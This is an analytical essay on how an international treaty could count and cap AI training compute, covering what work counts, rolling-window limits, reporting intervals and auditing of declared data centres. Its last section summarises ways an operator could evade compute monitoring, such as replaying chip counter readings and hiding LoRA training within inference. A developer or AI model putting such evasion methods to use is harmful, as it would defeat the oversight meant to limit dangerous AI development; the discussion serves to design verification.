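Everyone counts pre-training, and counting other work used to make little difference to the total. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. They also cite an estimate that post-training made up about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step. In the invented project, a rule that counted only pre-training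 would miss a third of the 9 × 10²³ FLOP that went into the final model.

In reinforcement learning, it is less clear whether to count the attempts the model generates, since generating them is inference. Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. The attempts meet the second condition, since they suit the model that produced them and would be much less useful for training another.

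Generation can take up a large share of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about a third of the operations needed to train on it. If the company generates four attempts for each one it trains on, 8 of every 14 operations go into generation. Only about 8.6 × 10²² of its 2 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning would then go into adjusting parameters.

That difference would determine whether the company complies with the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which caps post-training separately at 10²³ FLOP. The company has used twice the permitted amount if the attempts count, but is within the cap if they don't. Article II lists reinforcement learning and self-play among its examples of training runs, so the natural reading includes the attempts, but a treaty should say so explicitly. Article II appears to apply the post-training cap to new models as well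 as old ones, so this company could break the agreement even though its final model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP in all.

Safety training adjusts parameters like any other fine-tuning. The argument for exempting it is that, under a cap, compute used to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests cannot be used to make it more capable, so developers would do less safety training. Erben and colleagues advise against an exemption because safety methods often improve capabilities too, and it is hard to tell which purpose a given method serves. A small separate allowance would protect some safety training without exempting an unlimited amount.

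The European Commission lets developers exclude safety testing from the compute total if it is purely diagnostic. This covers evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The exclusion no longer applies if the developer later trains the model on the test results.

### Synthetic data

Generating synthetic data uses extra computation to improve a model, and the AI Act's explanatory text lists it among the activities that count. The European Commission includes this computation even for outputs the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to select the best 10.

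Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the computation used to generate reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the Act's text points the other way. They compare such data to text written by people, which a developer can use for any number of models. An auditor would also struggle to tell from a dataset which parts a model wrote, or which model wrote them. And if only data made in-house counted, a company that bought the same data would report a lower total. These are good arguments against counting the computation toward a particular model's total. They are weaker if the treaty limits a company's total use, because the company can record the computation once, when it generates the data.

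The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Under a cap, this exemption would give developers a reason to publish their synthetic data. The invented company could reduce its total from 9 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP by posting its practice problems online, and every other developer could then train on the problems.

### Teachers, graders and merged models

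In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student may learn from the teacher's answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information. The European Commission lets developers leave the compute used to train the teacher out of the student's total. Under its rule for synthetic data, however, the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher still appears to count.

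This leaves a gap in any per-model cap. A company could train a teacher model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, use it to help train a student with another 9 × 10²³, and then use the student as the next teacher. After three generations the company would have used 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, yet each model would be below a cap of 10²⁴ if running the teachers took little compute.

Counting the teacher's training in full would close the gap but create other problems. A teacher with ten students would be counted in ten totals. A developer who paid to use another company's model as a teacher might be unable to find out how much compute went into it. Anyone who distilled gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would exceed the cap however small the student was. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably work out how much of a student's ability comes from the compute spent on its teacher.

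For a teacher whose parameters stay fixed, the proposal would count only the compute used to run it. The proposal's test does not support this in every case. If the teacher predicts the next token in a fixed collection of text, its predictions do not depend on the student, so another student could reuse them. If the student writes the text and the teacher responds to it, the teacher's work depends on the student's current state.

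Developers also train auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues worked through an example from Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. AllenAI collected answers from several models, had another model grade them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better answers. Erben and colleagues left out the compute used to produce the answers and grades, because that data can be reused. They counted the training itself and the calculation of the probabilities that an earlier version of Tülu assigned to the answers, which together came to about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the original model had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 80,000 times as much. Tülu's average benchmark score nevertheless rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Counting every auxiliary step would have made no practical difference to the total, which would not have reflected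 this improvement.

Combining finished models matters much more. If a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each and makes them the experts in one larger model, the European Commission would add up their compute, giving 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, giving 9 × 10²³, on the grounds that combining models mainly reuses abilities the models already have. They recognise that a developer could hide compute this way, but saw no evidence of anyone doing so. A treaty cap would give developers a reason to try, so the sum is the safer rule.

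### Abandoned runs

The Frontier Model Forum does not count abandoned branches because the final model does not contain the results of that training. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare the lessons engineers take from such runs to those from earlier published research. The European Commission also excludes experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them.

Under a cap, this exclusion is difficult to check. A run is abandoned only if nobody later uses its parameters or outputs, so an inspector would have to confirm that the company had deleted the files or keep track of them indefinitely. A monitoring body also has to count a run while it is in progress, since nobody yet knows whether it will fail, and would have to subtract it if the company later abandoned it. The invented company would then get 3 × 10²³ FLOP back and keep everything its engineers had learned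 from the run.

Counting abandoned runs avoids this, although it penalises companies for software bugs and faulty hardware. Scher and colleagues partly adopt this approach by including large hyperparameter searches in their definition of a training run. In these searches, a developer trains a model repeatedly with different settings to find the best ones.

### How the EU's rules changed

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) was a draft from the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office decided which compute to count partly by when it was used, and excluded prototypes, small test runs and hyperparameter tuning that came before the main pre-training run. In the final guidelines, the Commission instead counts everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The exceptions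 for teacher models, reward models and public synthetic data are new.

| Work | Frontier Model Forum | AI Office draft | Final European Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | not mentioned | counts | counts, with discarded outputs | left out if reusable |
| Public synthetic data | not mentioned | no exception | left out | left out |
| Training a teacher | not mentioned | not mentioned | left out | left out if its parameters stay fixed |
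| Training a reward model | not mentioned | not mentioned | left out | left out unless the two models train each other |
| Abandoned runs | left out | left out if before main pre-training | left out if only people learn from them | left out |
| Existing models combined into one | count if trained further together | count | count | depends on the method |

The Commission says developers "need not" count the work on its list of exceptions, and that the list may change as technology evolves. That flexibility suits a regulator, which can revise its guidance, but parties to a treaty would need a procedure for agreeing on changes, because each new exception would effectively raise the cap.

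### Models that someone else trained

Many developers start from an openly available model. The European Commission counts the compute used to train that model toward the new model's total. Under a treaty cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, this rule would prohibit any further training of gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues avoid this by treating all further training of pre-agreement models as post-training, which is subject only to the 10²³ FLOP cap.

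Under the AI Act's final guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* explains. For gpt-oss-120B, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 17 times the post-training cap in the treaty draft. The AI Office had proposed a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for modifying models in the Act's highest-risk class.

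Like the cap on whole runs, the post-training cap does not limit the number of runs, so a developer could keep retraining the same model as long as inspectors approved each run. Applying the cap to the sum of all post-training on the same base model would prevent this. For an open model, that sum would have to include work by different companies, each starting from the parameters the previous one released.

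### Whose total

A treaty can count the total per training run, model, group of related models, developer, data centre or state. Each choice requires the monitoring body to know something different and leaves a different way around the limit.

| Total kept for | What the monitoring body must know | What the total can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run | where the run begins and ends | later runs that build on it |
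| Model | all the work that contributed to it | other models from the same base |
| Model family | which models share a base | a new family trained with the old one's help |
| Developer | who controls each job | work done through partners |
| Data centre | what the site's chips did | runs split between sites |
| State | all sites and companies under its authority | which company did the work |

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP and makes five versions of it, each using another 10²³ FLOP. Each version's total is 7 × 10²³ FLOP, but the whole family used 1.1 × 10²⁴. The AI Office proposed treating versions from the same large pre-training run as one model unless a later modification was very large. The Frontier Model Forum would have developers report only the best version in a fixed period, such as six months. That would save regulators from assessing many similar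 models, but it would not give a treaty body the family's total.

A total per developer avoids most disputes about which work contributed to which model. Erben and colleagues see the hardware-based method's inability to separate one kind of work from another as a disadvantage, but this matters much less if the limit covers all of a company's training. The invented company has used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP whether or not the abandoned run helped the final model, and its own teacher models count once, when it trains them. An inspector still has to separate training from ordinary inference and identify whose work the chips were doing.

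A total per developer also limits harmless work. If the company used 3 × 10²³ FLOP on a weather-forecasting model, it would have that much less for everything else. Setting its allowance at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would leave room for such projects, but the company could then use all of it on one dangerous run. A total per developer therefore works best alongside a cap per run.

States are responsible for these totals because they are the parties to the treaty. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to prevent prohibited development "within their borders and jurisdictions". If a company based in one country trains a model in another, both governments could be responsible. That overlap helps enforcement, but a limit on each state's total would need a rule for which state counts the compute.

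### Partners, cloud customers and several sites

Under the AI Act, whoever sells or releases a model is generally responsible for it. In one AI Office example, company A has company B develop a model and then puts it on the market, which makes A the provider. A training limit has to assign the work before a model is sold or released, and some models never reach the market. The treaty could count a run against the total of the organisation that directs it, defined as the one that chooses the code and data and receives the trained parameters.

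Work done on rented chips would usually count towards the cloud customer's total, not the data centre owner's. The owner would still report how many chip-hours each customer used, so that inspectors could compare that figure with the customer's declared total. Companies under common ownership would need to share one allowance, because otherwise a developer could set up a subsidiary for each new run.

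Joint projects need a stricter rule. Suppose two companies each have an allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP, and half of any joint run counts against each. Together they could train a single model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting the whole run against both companies would prevent this, but any national total based on company reports would then include the run twice. A state's total should therefore come from its data centres, where each operation takes place only once.

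When a run is spread over several sites, each site can record its share under a common run number, and the monitoring body can add the shares. This works only if the sites disclose that they are working on the same run. Scher and colleagues define a networked cluster to include chips in the same place, chips in different machines with a combined connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, and any chips networked to perform a job together. The last category covers distant sites with slow connections, but a connection's speed is easier to check than its purpose.

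### Exemptions and relabelling

Scher and colleagues allow exceptions to their treaty for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Without these exceptions, the treaty would block useful systems that pose little risk of becoming a superintelligence, but the exceptions also give developers a reason to describe ordinary training as exempt work. A company might call a general language model a medical assistant because it had added medical texts to the training data. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of cumulative compute encourages designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

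Itemised reports can limit this. Each company would list every large job, including exempt ones, with its chips, sites, dates, FLOP, claimed purpose and what happened to the resulting parameters. The items would have to add up to the total recorded from the hardware. Relabelling a job would move it to another line without reducing that total, and inspectors could concentrate on the largest exempt lines. For the invented company, the report would show a total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and identify the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that the company wanted to exclude.

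An itemised report shows how much work a company claims as exempt, but not whether the claim is true. To judge the supposed medical assistant, an inspector would have to examine the training data or test the model on other subjects. Scher and colleagues would also restrict any run above 10²² FLOP, whatever its stated purpose, to techniques on an approved list. A treaty could also cap each exempt category to limit how much extra training a company could gain from a false label.

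The draft gives companies a strong reason to label their work correctly. Under Article II, the parties would presume that unauthorised development that broke the limits was aimed at creating superintelligence. This presumption would also apply to a company that had honestly misread an exemption, so companies would need a way to get a ruling on doubtful cases before they began training.

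## The rolling window: limiting use over time

A limit on a company's total use has to specify a period, because using 10²⁴ FLOP in a month is a much faster rate of training than using 10²⁴ FLOP in ten years. The draft treaties limit each run's compute but not the number of runs. Limiting total use over a rolling window of, say, 90 days would close that gap.

### The rule

Let r(s) be the speed, in FLOP/s, at which a company does counted work at moment s. If the window has length W and the cap is C, the company complies as long as, at every moment t:

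U(t) = ∫ r(s) ds, taken from t − W to t, is at most C

The integral adds up speed multiplied by time, so U(t) is a total in FLOP. The company's headroom, C − U(t), shrinks as the company computes and grows as old work drops out of the window.

The examples below use a 90-day window and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose that cap for a single run, and it is used here only because it is familiar. A company that used the whole amount in the first three days of January would have no headroom until the start of April, when it would regain the full amount over three days. Under a per-run cap alone, it could start another run of the same size on 4 January.

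The window also slows chains in which developers use each model to train the next. Three generations at 9 × 10²³ FLOP each, as in the earlier distillation example, would take about six months under the rolling cap. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has proposed slowing such chains without counting FLOP. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. He prefers capability thresholds to compute caps.

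No published AI proposal appears to set a rolling cap on training FLOP. The closest is a scenario in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a study of how much computing power researchers used to develop better training methods. The scenario, which Barnett offers for analysis and not as treaty text, caps the operations that a company or researcher may use in a period, for example at 10²¹ FLOP per month. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about that much in a month. The budget would not be a rolling one, because it would reset at regular intervals or after an audit confirmed that nobody had used it for prohibited work.

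### Calendar periods, rolling windows and steady allowances

With calendar periods, each company gets a fresh allowance of C on dates known in advance, and an auditor needs only one total per period. But if a period ends on 31 March, a company with 10,000 H100-equivalents can use 10²⁴ FLOP in the last three days of March and another 10²⁴ in the first three days of April, using 2C in six days without breaking the rule. 2C is also the most it can use within the rule in any 90 days, because a span as long as one period touches at most two periods.

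A rolling window closes this gap, but the monitoring body has to know when each piece of work took place. Each piece stops counting toward the limit after 90 days, so a company that computes in bursts can repeat each burst 90 days later.

A steady allowance with a reserve smooths out the bursts. The company's use over any interval of length T may not exceed:

B + ρT

B is the reserve and ρ is a rate in FLOP/s. Network engineers use this rule to limit data traffic and call it a token bucket. It works like a bank account that receives ρ FLOP every second, holds at most B, and can't be overdrawn. Over any interval of T seconds, the company can use at most the starting balance, which is no more than B, plus the ρT FLOP added during the interval.

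The table compares the rules for a company with enough chips to use C in two days.

| Rule | Most use in any 90 days | Most use in any 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar periods of 90 days, C in each | 2C | 6C |
| Rolling window of 90 days, cap C | C | 5C |
| Steady allowance: reserve C/2, refilled at C/2 per 90 days | C | 2.5C |
| Steady allowance: reserve C/10, refilled at C per 90 days | 1.1C | 4.2C |

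Under the rolling window, a company can use up to 5C in a year, although a year contains only slightly more than four windows, because it can use C in bursts starting on days 0, 90, 180, 270 and 360. A steady allowance with a small reserve permits almost the same long-run use but prevents these bursts, which helps if the limit is only monitored, since a burst may be over before anyone reads the meter. However, a company with a steady allowance could no longer train a model in three days on a large cluster and then leave the chips to other work for the rest of the quarter. The rolling window is also easier to put into a treaty, because the whole obligation is "no more than C in any 90 days".

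Regulators use limits of this kind in other fields. Many air pollution permits in the United States limit a plant's emissions over any twelve consecutive months, and the operator calculates a new twelve-month sum at the end of each month. International standards for people who work with radiation limit the dose to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years (100 in total), with no more than 50 in any single year. The radiation standard is the more useful model for training compute because it limits both the long-run total and how much of it can fall in a single year.

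### Why single runs still need a cap

A rolling cap limits how fast a company can train a model, but not how much compute the training can use in total. A run that uses the full cap, C, every 90 days for a year totals about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap. The run doesn't have to be continuous, because developers can save the model's parameters and resume training later.

Suppose a company with 10,000 H100-equivalents wanted to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It could train in three bursts of three days each, waiting between bursts for its headroom to return, and finish on day 183. Repeating the training of gpt-oss-120B, at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take five bursts and finish on day 363. Both runs would stay under the rolling cap throughout but exceed the per-run cap in the MIRI draft.

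A treaty that uses a window therefore also needs a cap on each training run. When a developer resumes training from saved parameters, the compute used in earlier sessions has to count toward that cap. If each session counted as a new run, a developer could avoid the cap by stopping and restarting.

### From a cap to a number of chips

A cap over a window corresponds to an average speed, and so to a number of chips:

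number of chips = C ÷ (W × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per 90 days (7.776 million seconds) allows an average of 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. An H100 running in 16-bit format at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 325 of them running continuously would reach the cap. A company with 325 H100-equivalents or fewer could not exceed the cap at that utilisation and in that format, so a monitoring body could largely rely on counting chips. In 8-bit format, half as many chips would reach the cap.

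The result depends heavily on the chip's rated speed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), a proposal for tradable limits on the computing behind AI services, rates the H100 at 133.8 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, while the usual figure is 989 trillion. The lower figure appears to exclude the chip's special circuits for matrix multiplication, which do most of the computation in training. At the lower rating, the same cap would seem to correspond to 2,400 chips. A treaty should therefore list the rated speeds in an annex.

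The window's length determines how unevenly a company can spread its use. In the next table, the average speed stays at 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so shorter windows have smaller caps.

| Window | Cap (FLOP) | Time in which 10,000 H100-equivalents use the whole cap |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 11.9 days |
| 90 days | 10²⁴ | 2.9 days |
| 30 days | 3.3 × 10²³ | 23 hours |
| 1 day | 1.1 × 10²² | 47 minutes |
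| 1 hour | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 2 minutes |

If the cap shrinks in proportion to the window, shortening the window gradually turns the rule into a limit on computing speed. With a one-hour window, a company can hardly use more than 325 chips at a time, and as the window approaches zero, it may never exceed 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Shortening the window while leaving the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would relax the rule, since the company could use that amount more often.

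Miotti and colleagues cap processing speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which would allow up to 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or 78 times the cap in these examples.

Speed limits and rolling windows also restrict different kinds of research. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine took a negligible number of operations to develop, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers could test without training whole models. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware. For example, the ZeRO team used machines with a combined speed of about 50 H100s to develop its method for dividing training among many chips. The project would have used very little of a 90-day cap, but a strict speed limit could have stopped it.

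Barnett tested two strict caps, one equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and the other equal to the capacity of eight H100s. He found that even these caps would each have allowed about half of the innovations. He compared each project's total with the cap, which he notes exaggerates the effect because researchers could use less compute or run their hardware for longer. A limit that renews each period would restrict them even less, since they could spread one project over several periods.

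### How often to take readings

At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP in a day, about a third of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. The table shows the most FLOP that clusters of different sizes could perform between two readings, as a percentage of that cap.

| Time between readings | 325 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 14% |
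| 1 day | 1.1% | 3.4% | 34% | 340% |
| 1 week | 8% | 24% | 240% | 2,400% |
| 2 weeks | 16% | 48% | 480% | 4,800% |

These figures assume ordinary 16-bit work. In 8-bit format at 60% utilisation, the same chips would be three times as fast, and 10,000 of them would reach the cap in 23 hours. A monitoring body should use this faster rate to decide how often to read each site. To keep use since the last reading below 5% of the cap, it would have to read a 10,000-chip site about every 70 minutes, while a 325-chip site could report every day and a half.

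*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that AI companies publish a report on their compute use every two weeks. That interval suits the paper's proposal, one of the AI Futures plans to limit research to a share of a company's compute. But under a cap on total FLOP, a company with 10,000 chips could use almost five times the limit before its next report was due.

Their logs would be more useful than the reports for this purpose. Each entry records the chip-hours a job used and when it ran, so an auditor could reconstruct the company's use over any 90 days, provided the entries cover short enough periods. The reporting schedule affects how late the auditor learns of a violation, and the length of time each entry covers affects how accurately the auditor can date it.

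Coarse entries can also hide use above the cap. Suppose the monitoring body records one total per day and checks every block of 90 whole days. The company runs its chips for the second half of day 1, does some more work over the following weeks, and runs them again for the first half of day 91. Days 1 to 90 and days 2 to 91 can each add up to exactly C, but the 90 days from noon on day 1 to noon on day 91 include both bursts. With 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation, each burst is 17% of the cap, so the company has used 1.17C in those 90 days.

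In general, the excess can reach half of what the company's chips can do in one recording interval, but never more than C. Calendar periods are the extreme case because the recording interval is as long as the window, and the excess can reach C. Hourly entries would reduce the error to 0.7% for the same cluster. Another option is to count all of any day that falls partly within the window, which overstates use slightly but ensures that no violation is missed.

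### Warnings and corrections

A warning before use reaches the cap is more useful than a report afterward. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical monitoring methods, describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies. The companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

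With a rolling window, a fixed fraction of the cap is a poor trigger for warnings. After a warning at 80% of the cap, a company with 10,000 chips has 14 hours left and one with 100,000 chips has 84 minutes. A company that runs 310 chips all year stays at 95% of the cap because old use drops out as fast as new use comes in, so its warning would never switch off. A better trigger is the projected time until the company reaches the cap, accounting for the use that is about to drop out.

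Chips could also track their own usage. Ansari describes a design in which small security circuits hold a usage allowance that counts down with each authorised computation. A steady allowance would suit this design because an authority could top up the chips at a constant rate. With a rolling window, each top-up would have to match the amount of compute the company used 90 days earlier. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development.

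Recorded totals will sometimes turn out to be wrong. Suppose a company reports using 95% of the cap and later finds that its utilisation was 44%, not 40%. Its use was then 104.5% of the cap, and every window that included that period needs recalculating. To avoid going over the cap in this way, companies would have to stay some way below it, so measurement uncertainty reduces how much compute they can safely use.

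The treaty also has to specify which date a correction belongs to. If a company discovers in June that it left out 10²³ FLOP in January, a correction dated January has no effect on its current headroom, because January is outside the window. The company would benefit from finding its mistakes late. The treaty could assign the missing FLOP to January when determining whether the company broke the limit, and also deduct them from its headroom in June. Either way, companies have to keep their records for much longer than 90 days.

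### The first window

On the day the treaty takes effect, a 90-day window covers a period when no limit applied. If earlier training counts toward the total, a company that has just finished a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP starts at five times the cap and may have to wait up to three months before training anything. The monitoring body would also have to rely on logs from before any inspector arrived. If earlier training doesn't count, every company can use the full cap at once, even if it has just finished a last round of unrestricted training.

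Phasing in the allowance avoids both problems. During the first 90 days, the treaty could limit a company's use since the start to C multiplied by the fraction of the window that has passed. The company could then use up to 10²³ FLOP by day 9 and 5 × 10²³ by day 45. No rule of this kind prevents companies from rushing to train models before the treaty begins.

Companies could also prepare by generating training data early and saving it for later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses this risk for a different measure, a temporary pause in which companies could use their chips only to serve customers. The same could happen under a window if the treaty did not count synthetic data generation toward the limit. A company that had used up its headroom in three days could spend the other 87 days producing data for its next run.

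### Saving and selling unused allowance

Unused allowance expires under a rolling window. A company that has trained nothing for two years has the same 10²⁴ FLOP available as one that has trained nothing for 90 days. Drafters could instead let companies save their unused allowance or sell it to others, as many governments do with carbon emission permits.

Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system for AI. A governing body would give companies free allowances each year, which they could use, sell or save for later years. The system would apply only to inference, not training, because they think a cap on the FLOP used for development would be unrealistic and would harm research. The allowances would be in units of power, such as one megawatt, which a company would convert into FLOP according to the efficiency of its hardware. A megawatt is a rate, so strictly speaking it limits how fast a company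 can compute. A limit on the year's total would have to be in megawatt-hours.

Their method of distributing allowances would not suit a treaty either. A company's allowance is its output, measured in FLOP used, multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor, so a company that runs more AI gets a larger allowance. This rewards efficiency without holding back growth, as they intend, but it sets no fixed ceiling.

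Their mathematical model illustrates the difference between putting a price on FLOP and capping them. A company chooses how many FLOP, x, to use. More FLOP reduce its model's error, which equals x⁻ᵏ, where k is a positive constant. Each FLOP costs a to perform. Without trading, the best choice is:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If the company can sell an unused FLOP for b, then using one costs it a + b in total, and the best choice becomes:

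x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and b equal to a, use falls by 29%. The size of the company's allowance appears in neither formula, because the model lets a company buy any amount at a fixed price. The model therefore shows that a price reduces use, but not that total use would stay under a cap. In a real market with a fixed number of allowances, the price would rise until demand matched supply. The model also leaves out saving allowances for later years, because it covers only one year.

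Saving is the more dangerous of the two for a training limit. At C per 90 days, a company that saved its allowance for two years would have about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 chips could use all of it in 24 days. AI Futures Project has a related worry about idle hardware, which it compares to dry tinder. If an international agreement left much computing power unused and then collapsed, AI could advance very fast. Saved allowances would make a similar surge legal while the treaty was still in force. Drafters who want to allow some saving can use the steady allowance, which already permits it up to the reserve B.

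Trading does not raise the combined limit, but it can concentrate use. If ten companies each had a cap of C and one bought all the headroom of the other nine, it could use 10C in 90 days. A cap per run would still prevent it from using all of that on one model. Trading would also bring total use closer to the combined limit, because companies would sell headroom that would otherwise expire.

The monitoring body should also record a sale of headroom for both companies on the day the buyer uses it, and subtract that amount from the seller's headroom until then. Suppose a company buys 10²³ FLOP of headroom on day 0 and uses it on day 10. If the body dates the credit to the sale, the credit drops out of the window on day 90, but the use stays in the window until day 100. For those ten days, the company could be over its cap without having done any new work.

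Trading between states would be harder to accept than trading between companies in one country. Two rivals that have agreed to equal limits would have little reason to let a third state sell its unused allowance to one of them.

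## Measuring and auditing use in declared data centres

An auditor has to find out what the chips in a declared data centre were doing as well as how many there were. Suppose one company runs a centre with 1,000 H100s under a rolling cap of 10²⁴ FLOP of training per 90 days. The chips provide 2.16 million chip-hours over that period. The company reports 540,000 chip-hours of training at 40% utilisation, or 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the cap. It reports another 1.51 million as inference and 110,000 as idle time and repairs. If the reported inference was also training at the same utilisation, the company's training total was 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the cap.

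### Five sources for one reading

Counters on the chip tally operations, instructions, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. Driver software reads the counters, and a scheduler records which job was using the chip. The company converts these records into chip-hours and FLOP, adds them up and sends the total to the monitoring body. The company controls the equipment used for all of this, so it could falsify the figure at any step. Inspectors can get a separate reading from a meter on the power supply or a tap on the network.

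| Source | What it measures | What it cannot tell | Who controls it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's job logs | which job used which chips, and when | whether the job's label is true | the operator | in everyday use |
| Cloud usage records | chip-hours, chip types and network layout for each customer | what the customer's code does, or what it runs elsewhere | the cloud company | in use for billing |
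| Counters on the chip | operations, instructions and data movement | what the work was for | the operator, through drivers and firmware | counters exist, but secure metering needs research |
| Power draw | energy use and its rhythm | the exact number of operations | inspectors, if they own the meter | coarse metering is in use, but identifying training is experimental |
| Network traffic | data passing between chips | work inside a single chip | inspectors, if both sides have vetted the tap | taps and analysis methods need development |

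Cloud records are useful because the company that keeps them is not the one whose training the treaty limits. Ansari rates them as ready to use now. However, each cloud company sees only its own customers' use, so if a developer splits its work among several providers, none sees the total. If the developer owns the data centre, no second company has records to compare.

Adapting the counters already on an H100 would be the cheapest way to meter FLOP on the chip. Ansari considers it the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because the counters are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging. Gargiulo and Kulp point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that an operator could replay readings from an authorised job while running a hidden one. No analysis of the readings would then reveal the hidden job.

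In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that it will be possible to circumvent the first three until much more research is done. They designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but the cap in the example is low enough for 325 H100s to reach in 90 days.

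### A FLOP log that the operator cannot rewrite

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding two parts to each AI chip. A guarantee processor would monitor the chip's work and check it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. For monitoring, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering. If the device must also enforce a limit on future use, the enclosure must be able to disable the chip before an attacker gets past it.

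In their preferred design, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes in and out of the chip, so inspectors don't have to trust the chip's internal workings. One way to build this is to modify the network card, which outside engineers might be able to do without the chip manufacturer's help. They could then fit the new cards to existing chips. Building the processor into new chips would be more secure but slower. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development.

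Petrie and Aarne include verifiable FLOP counting for training on many chips as an example of what the device could do. A log for this purpose would need an entry for each chip and each short period, with:

- the chip's identity and the start and end times
- the number of operations and their format
- a run number shared by all the chips on the job
- hashes of the program and of the parameters before and after the work

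A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The hash at the end of one entry should match the hash at the start of the next, so a mismatch shows that an entry is missing or false.

The monitoring body can total a 90-day window by adding up the dated training entries. A cap per run also requires it to add up the work behind each model, which makes it easy to count operations twice. Suppose 1,000 chips each perform 10¹⁸ operations and then combine their results. Each chip now holds a copy of parameters that took 10²¹ FLOP, and each copy carries that tally. The chips then perform another 10¹⁸ operations each and combine their results again. If the log adds the 1,000 tallies together, the total jumps to about 10²⁴ FLOP, although the chips have performed only 2 × 10²¹. Giving every entry a unique number and adding each entry once prevents this error.

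Such a log would be small. At 200 bytes per entry and one entry per chip per minute, the example site would produce 26 gigabytes in 90 days. Saving enough of the training state to repeat parts of a run takes far more space. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the size of Trinity Large, one saved state at 12 bytes per parameter takes 4.8 terabytes, and hourly saves for 33 days would take 3.8 petabytes, about 150,000 times as much as the log. A treaty might therefore require companies to keep the log for years but the saved states only until an audit is complete.

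### Telling training from inference

Workload classification uses outside signals to infer whether chips are training a model. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy on cloud systems whose users were not trying to hide anything. Inference is the hardest work to distinguish from training because both involve a forward pass, and an operator can hide the rest of each training step among genuine inference.

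Generating attempts for reinforcement learning produces the same physical signals as answering customers' queries, and so does generating synthetic data. If the treaty counts either as training, an inspector has to find out where the outputs went.

For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected on-chip readings from 93 training, 40 inference and 19 non-AI workloads, and disguised 59 of the training workloads. Their classifier reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip but caught only 43% of the best-hidden training. To hide training this way, the operator uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and spreads the updates thinly through ordinary inference.

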